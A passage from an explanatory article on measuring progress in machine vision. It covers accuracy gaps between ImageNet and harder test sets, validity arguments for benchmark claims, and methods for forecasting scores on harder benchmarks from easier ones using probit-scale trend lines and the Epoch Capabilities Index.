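Mayo and colleagues interpret the unchanged gaps as a sign that most model families hardly improve on hard images. A milder interpretation is possible because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a larger model gains one probit unit on all images, and its ObjectNet score stays one unit below its ImageNet score. On easy images, where scores approach 100%, the gap can shrink from 14 points to 2. On hard images, ImageNet and ObjectNet scores of 50% and 16% would rise to 84% and 50%, so the gap would stay at 34 points although the model had improved just as much. To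 distinguish the two interpretations, researchers need to compare accuracies on hard images as well as gaps. CLIP's result is harder to explain by the 100% limit, because its gap shrinks on hard images, where scores are far from 100%. This suggests a real difference.

Cropping the images also limits the experiment, because it removes the surrounding clutter that causes many of the errors on ObjectNet. The models are from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't cover later multimodal models. But viewing time has an advantage over most ways of choosing hard images because it depends on people rather than on a particular model's weaknesses, so an image's measured difficulty doesn't fall when models improve.

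### Simple tasks that strong models fail

Some tasks that people find easy have been surprisingly hard for models with high scores elsewhere. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, while programs built for the task reach about 99.87%. A model can therefore match good networks at sorting photographs into a thousand classes and still read digits less accurately than much older programs.

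The multimodal models of early 2026 show a similar contrast. In Alibaba Cloud's results, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B answered about four in five of MMMU-Pro's college questions but solved only about half of BabyVision's basic visual puzzles, and Qwen3.5-397B passed 50% only with a code interpreter. The two tests have different formats, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't give a meaningful accuracy gap. But knowledge and reasoning can make up for weak visual perception more on college questions than on puzzles about shapes or positions.

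Stronger models have come out since, and scores on such tests can rise quickly, especially if developers train on similar puzzles. A later high score would show that a model can solve these puzzles, but it would show better general vision only if the model also improved on other simple tasks without such training. The evidence so far is mixed, since Alibaba Cloud's newer model improved at counting but hardly at all on spatial relations.

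### From an ImageNet score to a claim about progress

Psychologists face a similar problem when they use answers on an intelligence test to draw conclusions about a person's general ability. They ask what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, an approach called validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to benchmarks. In their notation, M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the extra assumptions, and I for the conclusion:

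M(F) ∧ A → I

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the scores support the conclusion only together with the assumptions. For ImageNet, the argument has three steps.

| Step | What it claims about a score | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would hold on new images of the same kind | The models don't depend on the test images; the images are independent draws from one source; there are enough of them |
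| Extrapolation | It would hold on other classification benchmarks | Performance is similar on other relevant tasks and images; scores under one measure are informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | It describes image classification as such | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task; its images represent the classes; its measure reflects success |

Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the first step well supported, even though researchers have reused the same test images for years. Absolute scores mostly fail to extrapolate, because accuracy can drop sharply after small changes in the images. Rankings extrapolate much better, since a model that leads on ImageNet tends to lead on other benchmarks too. They conclude that ImageNet can support claims about which models are better, but that claims about how accurate those models would be elsewhere need much more caution.

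ImageNot and Kornblith's 12 datasets support the ranking claim for images collected from the web, but the six practical datasets suggest that it does not hold for every kind of image. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, a higher score was only weakly related to performance on eye scans, leaf diseases or satellite images. For medical or scientific images, a buyer would need to test the models on the task itself.

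Conceptualisation also has weaknesses. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even when several apply. Its top-5 measure counts "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, although four of the guesses are absurd. The viewing-time results also show that ImageNet's photographs include few of the difficult views that people can still recognise, so they don't fully represent even the classes it covers.

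An accuracy gap is the difference between two absolute scores, and absolute scores extrapolate badly. A narrowing gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch supports a claim about those two kinds of picture, but a claim about a third kind needs evidence that the models also improved there. Stable rankings don't provide that evidence, because models can keep the same order while every gap widens, as they did on ImageNot.

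The evidence supports the claim of real progress in classifying web images. Newer designs learn new classes of web images better than older ones, and CLIP's smaller gap on hard images suggests that broader training can also help with difficult views. The evidence doesn't support the same claim for specialised images or for groups that are rare in the training data.

Better classification doesn't guarantee progress on other parts of seeing, such as counting, judging positions and following lines. The multimodal results support separate claims about particular tasks, such as better counting and better answers to college questions. To show better vision in general, a model should improve on a varied set of simple visual tasks that its developers didn't train it for, with the same tools and scoring as the older model.

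## Forecasting a harder benchmark from an easier one

The trend lines are weak evidence about general vision, but they can still help forecast a model's score on a harder test. The forecast only requires that future models stay on the line earlier models followed, even if we don't know what the score measures. On CIFAR-10, later models stayed close to the line as long as it was fitted to converted scores instead of raw percentages.

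### The procedure

The forecast takes seven steps:

1. Collect models that have scores on both benchmarks. Keep the classes, prompts, tools and number of attempts the same for every model, and include weak models as well as strong ones.
2. Correct each score for guessing and for errors in the answer key. If blind guessing earns c and a perfect model would earn m, the corrected score is k = (score − c) / (m − c).
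3. Convert k to the probit scale: z = Φ⁻¹(k).
4. Fit a line through the models: harder z = u × easier z + v.
5. Plot the record scores on the easier benchmark against their dates, on the probit scale, and extend the trend to the date of interest.
6. Put the result through the line from step 4 and convert it back to a percentage: score = c + (m − c) × Φ(z), using the harder benchmark's own c and m.
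7. Repeat the calculation with other plausible values for the slope, the offset, the speed of progress and the ceiling, and report the range of answers along with the central one.

The correction in step 2 can be large. On a test with four options per question and a ceiling of 95%, a score of 80% becomes 55/70, or 79%, but a score of 40% becomes only 21%.

The ceiling is usually the hardest number to find. A careful audit of the labels is the best way to estimate it, but pooling many models' results gives a rough lower limit. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Between them, the models had solved 87% of the tasks, so the ceiling is probably no lower than that. The best single model scored 80.9%.

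Step 5 works badly if the easier benchmark is nearly saturated, because the last few records depend on a handful of images. In that case, a forecaster can instead use a measure of skill built from many benchmarks.

The line also predicts the harder-benchmark score of one particular model, the leader on the easier benchmark. Another model of similar skill may do better on the harder benchmark, so when several companies are close together at the top, the best score on it will tend to be slightly above the forecast.

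### A test on old data

The CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues allow a fair trial of steps 3, 4 and 6. Suppose a forecaster had seen only four of the weaker models in their main table: random features, cuda-convnet, a VGG network and ResNet-110. The best of these scores 93.5% on the original pictures. Two lines through the four models, calculated from the published scores, are:

- raw percentages: new accuracy = 1.56 × original accuracy − 60.8
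- probit scale: new z = 0.97 × original z − 0.41

The table shows what each line predicts for three stronger models on the rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.1.

| Model | Original score | Raw line predicts | Probit line predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 91.0% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

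The raw line underpredicts by more as the models improve, and it misses PyramidNet's score by 2.4 points. The probit line is never off by more than 0.7 points, which is within the sampling error of a test with 2,000 pictures. Both predictions require each model's score on the original pictures, so this checks the link between the two test sets, not the forecast of progress over time.

The two kinds of line give more different predictions as scores approach 100%. For a model that scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues' 2019 raw line predicts 95.5% on CIFAR-10.1. PyramidNet had already reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10.1 with a lower CIFAR-10 score. Even for a perfect CIFAR-10 score, the line predicts only 96.3% on CIFAR-10.1, which implies that no model could score higher.

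A constant probit gap of 0.45 predicts 98.3% for the same model. That is about 3 points higher than the raw line predicts, and it means an error rate of 1.7% instead of 4.5%. The probit gaps of the 30 models in the 2018 experiment ran from 0.40 to 0.57, which gives a forecast range of 97.8% to 98.5%. Sampling error adds about 0.6 points either way. Any model that clearly beats 96.3% on CIFAR-10.1 would refute the raw line, while a score around 97% would fit neither forecast well.

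On ImageNet the scores are further from 100%, so the choice of scale matters less. For a model with 91% accuracy on the original photographs, the line fitted to raw accuracies predicts 80.8% on ImageNetV2. If the model instead has the same probit gap as PNASNet, the best model on the original photographs in 2019, the prediction is about 83.7%. PNASNet's gap is 0.36.

These rules can be tested on two models that were not in the 2019 experiment. The ResNet-101 that OpenAI compared with CLIP scores 76.2% on ImageNet, well inside the range of the models used to fit the line. The raw line predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2, the probit gap predicts 63.8%, and the measured score is 64.3%. Noisy Student scores 88.3% on ImageNet, five points above PNASNet. The raw line predicts 77.8% on ImageNetV2, the probit gap predicts 79.7%, and the measured score is 80.8%. The probit forecast is off by 1.1 points and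 the raw line by 3.0. Noisy Student was also trained on 300 million extra images, which may explain why it did better than either rule predicts.

### The time lag

Forecasters often want to know when models will reach a given score, as well as how high scores will be. The time lag is the time between the frontier reaching a given score on the easier benchmark and reaching the same score on the harder one.

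Suppose the frontier on the easier benchmark rises by g probit units a year, and the score on the harder benchmark is always d units lower. The line between them then has a slope of 1. When the easier benchmark reaches some score, the harder one still has d units to go, and at g units a year that takes:

time lag = d / g

The score no longer appears in the formula, so the lag is the same at 70% as at 97%. In the invented example below, g is 0.25 and d is 0.5, so the lag is two years.

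| Year | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 9.2 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 97.7% | 1.7 |

Each score on the harder benchmark equals the easier benchmark's score from two years earlier. Over the six years, the gap in points shrinks by almost 90%, but the lag stays at two years.

The constant two-year lag makes short forecasts simple. In year 4, a forecaster can use the easier benchmark's scores from years 3 and 4 as the forecast for the harder benchmark in years 5 and 6, without extending a trend. Forecasts more than two years ahead depend on a guess about future progress on the easier benchmark.

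The lag changes if the slope isn't 1. With slope u and offset v, the lag at probit score z is:

time lag = (z(1 − u) − v) / (u × g)

With u = 0.8, v = −0.5 and g = 0.25, the harder benchmark trails the easier one by 3.5 years at a score of 84% and by 4.5 years at 98%. A harder benchmark with a wide spread of difficulty therefore falls further behind in time as scores rise, even though the gap in points narrows.

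The lag also depends on how fast the field is moving. If the rate of progress doubles and stays there, the lag, d/g, halves, even though the harder images are as hard as before. A shrinking lag can therefore reflect faster progress in general, so the forecaster should check whether records on the easier benchmark sped up too.

The ImageNet contest gives a rough idea of a real lag. In 2018, PNASNet's top-5 accuracy on the rebuilt test set was about 89%, the accuracy that won the original contest in 2013. The lag at that level was therefore at most about five years, since an earlier model may have passed 89% on the rebuilt test set if it had been available then.

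### One scale for many benchmarks

Forecasting from a single easier benchmark stops working when that benchmark saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

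score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is low for benchmarks that mix very easy and very hard tasks.

The formula leads back to the trend lines. On the logit scale, the score on an easier benchmark E is α_E(C − D_E), and the score on a harder benchmark H is α_H(C − D_H). Eliminating C gives:

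logit of H = (α_H / α_E) × logit of E + α_H × (D_E − D_H)

Every pair of benchmarks in the index therefore has its own trend line, even if no model has scores on both. If some models have scores on an old and a middling benchmark, and others on the middling and a new one, scores on the middling benchmark establish how far apart the old and new ones are in difficulty. To ensure enough of this overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores.

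A computer program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The predictions stay the same if every C and D increases by the same amount, or if every C and D doubles and every slope halves. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The published index uses the same method with more convenient units.

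The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.9 and a slope of 3, a model at GPT-5's level would score 32%. At the estimated rate, a frontier model a year later would be at 3.20 and score 71%, or between 65% and 78% across the confidence interval.

Ho and colleagues tested the trend by using only data up to September 2024 to forecast the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that raised the frontier after that date was a reasoning model.

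Applied retrospectively to the whole record, their software estimates that the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. The time lag between two benchmarks with equal slopes and difficulties one unit apart would be 2.8 years at the older pace and 1.5 years at the newer one.

The index has clear limits as a guide to vision. Ho and colleagues write that their benchmarks are probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. The visual tests include VPCT, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, and GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. GeoBench is one of the benchmarks that the index's single scale predicts poorly. Google's Gemini models do better on it than the scale predicts, and several of Anthropic's Claude models do worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a Claude model does better than predicted and a Gemini model does worse.

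Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two factors explained most of the differences in scores. One was general capability, and the other combined strong coding with poor vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. So vision is at least partly separate from what the index measures, and index-based forecasts of vision scores will tend to be too high for some companies' models and too low for others.

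The same method would work on visual benchmarks alone if enough models had scores on several of them. The forecaster should avoid including two versions of nearly the same test, such as MMMU and MMMU-Pro, which share questions, because the method would count it twice. The basic formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, so multiple-choice scores need the correction for guessing first.

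### How steadily records improve

Extending a trend assumes that each new record will improve on the last by a similar amount. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied the size of these improvements. They began with speedrunning, in which people try to finish a computer game as fast as possible, because its world records are plentiful and well documented. They then collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, up to November 2021.

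Their model describes the drop in the error rate R, on the logit scale, from one record to the next:

log(logit of R_t − logit of R_t+1) = α + β × log(t) + random noise

Here t counts the records on that benchmark. In the model, each benchmark has its own α and β, which vary around common averages, so the estimates for a benchmark with only three or four records also draw on data from the others. The average α is −1.55 and the average β is −0.57.

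These averages imply that a typical first improvement is about 0.21 logits, which would cut an error rate from 20% to 16.8%, or from 2% to 1.6%. Later improvements are typically smaller. The first six total about 0.73 logits, and the next six about half that.

However, the noise is large enough that about one improvement in sixty should be at least ten times the typical size for its place in the sequence. Erdil and Sevilla also conclude that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible. Their model beats a forecast of no improvement, though that is a weak test. It predicts how big the next record will be, but not when it will come. Because no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, Erdil and Sevilla couldn't tell whether the steps shrink in this way or faster.

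If records on one benchmark arrive at an even pace but each improves on the last by less, skill as measured there grows more and more slowly, and the time lag gets longer instead of staying constant. Ho and colleagues found steady growth across many benchmarks, with harder ones taking over as the easier ones saturate. A forecast for a single benchmark should allow for a slowdown that the index wouldn't show.

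*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) provides a base rate for how often progress is steady. It covers 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from a public database, only about half of which had results from three or more dates. It sorts the histories of results by shape for benchmarks with at least five records spread over at least a year. A benchmark can have several histories because papers may report several measures on it.

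| Shape of the record | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

On these figures, extending a straight line through a new benchmark's early scores gives a wrong forecast more often than a right one. In more than a fifth of cases, the early scores would have suggested no progress.

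The shapes may exaggerate how irregular progress is, because a steady rise in skill can produce all three. If the frontier starts at 2% and gains half a probit unit a year, its scores run 2%, 7%, 16%, 31%, 50%, 69%, 84%, 93% and 98%. The first four scores alone look like a slow start followed by a sudden rise, and the last four alone look like saturation. Sorting the histories after converting them to the probit scale would show how much of the irregularity is real.

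Ott and colleagues also point out that a record may be flat because the benchmark has reached its ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have moved on. Their data end in mid-2022 and pool vision with language, so the shares are a starting point for a vision benchmark, not a measured rate.

### How published forecasts have fared

Few people have published forecasts for visual benchmarks and then checked them. The best record comes from a contest described in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Of the two visual benchmarks, Something-Something V2 tests whether a model can recognize what people are doing with objects in short video clips, and the other measures accuracy on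 CIFAR-10 pictures with small changes designed to fool the model.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |
| Something-Something V2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| MMLU (exam questions in text) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |

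Both visual results fell inside the forecasters' 90% ranges, though some way from the middle, and both language results fell outside. The visual forecasts may have been more accurate mainly because those scores changed less. Judging the forecasters' skill fairly would require comparing their forecasts with a prediction of no change, as Erdil and Sevilla did.

The size of the MATH error also depended heavily on luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. Records improve in irregular jumps, so a forecast for a single day can miss badly even when the forecast for the following year is sound.

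The 2023 follow-up covered only MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt, who had added his own predictions, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best. In a separate tournament, forecasters with strong general track records had at first put only a 5% chance on MATH exceeding 55% by 2024, but the best score was already 69.6% in June 2023.

Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how many points each might add. He got most of the list right but forgot that newer models would also train on more data. Such a list is useful alongside a trend line for vision, because new training data has also moved vision models furthest off the line.

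In a newer survey by AI Digest, 421 people predicted at the end of 2024 what the best scores on five benchmarks would be a year later. OSWorld came closest to a pure test of vision. In it, a model carries out simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document, usually by looking at the screen. The best score was 24.5% when people made their forecasts. The median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, so forecasters expected about three quarters of the actual rise.

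The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of security tasks, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI reports that some people who guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified had reasoned that scores climb quickly to the ceiling once they reach the steep part of the curve. Those who guessed too low on Cybench often hadn't extended the existing trend. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the group still underestimated the OSWorld result.

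### When the forecast fails

A linear fit between accuracy on an easier benchmark and a harder one fails when the harder one was adversarially filtered. On ImageNet-A, which was filtered using ResNet-50, weaker models score close to chance whatever their ImageNet accuracy, so a line fitted to them predicts almost no progress. The slope can be estimated only from models better than the one used for filtering, and there may be none when the benchmark is released.

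Models trained on new kinds of data fall on a different line. The probit gap of 0.36 would have put CLIP at 63.8% on ImageNetV2, but it scored 70.1%. The error is far larger on sketches. When a new family of models arrives, the forecaster should test a few of them on both benchmarks before using the old line for the rest. If those few lie above the line by a similar amount on the probit scale, the old slope with a new offset may still work.

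A slope estimated from too few shared models is highly uncertain. For example, a probit line through the scores of four models from the 2024 comparison of MMMU and MMMU-Pro (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) has a slope of 1.43 after correction for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 87.2% on MMMU, for which this line predicts 84.0% on MMMU-Pro. Assuming instead that the probit gap between the two benchmarks stays the same as GPT-4o's gives a prediction of 75.7%. The actual score was 81.0%, which is 3.0 points below the first prediction and 5.3 points above the second. The four models were too similar in skill to give a reliable slope, and the estimate depended largely on GPT-4o mini, the weakest of them. A forecast made in 2024 should have given a range at least as wide as the difference between the two predictions.

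Scores near zero also make forecasts unreliable. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between one right answer and three is 0.45 probit units, as large as the gap between CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version. Two lucky guesses could shift the forecast by years. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them lie on the flat part of the curve. If so, forecasts of scores on a new benchmark would be too low. Easier subquestions, like those in ZeroBench, can help because weak models can answer some of them.

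Finally, scores can change because the test conditions change. Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources that don't run every model with the same supporting software, which must account for some of the scatter around their curve. A forecast also needs to specify which tools models may use. Soon after Steinhardt's 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs reached 84.3% on MATH. Readers of his post disagreed about whether that result should count, because the competitions that the questions come from don't allow calculators. Counting it would have raised the record by almost 15 points, from 69.6%.
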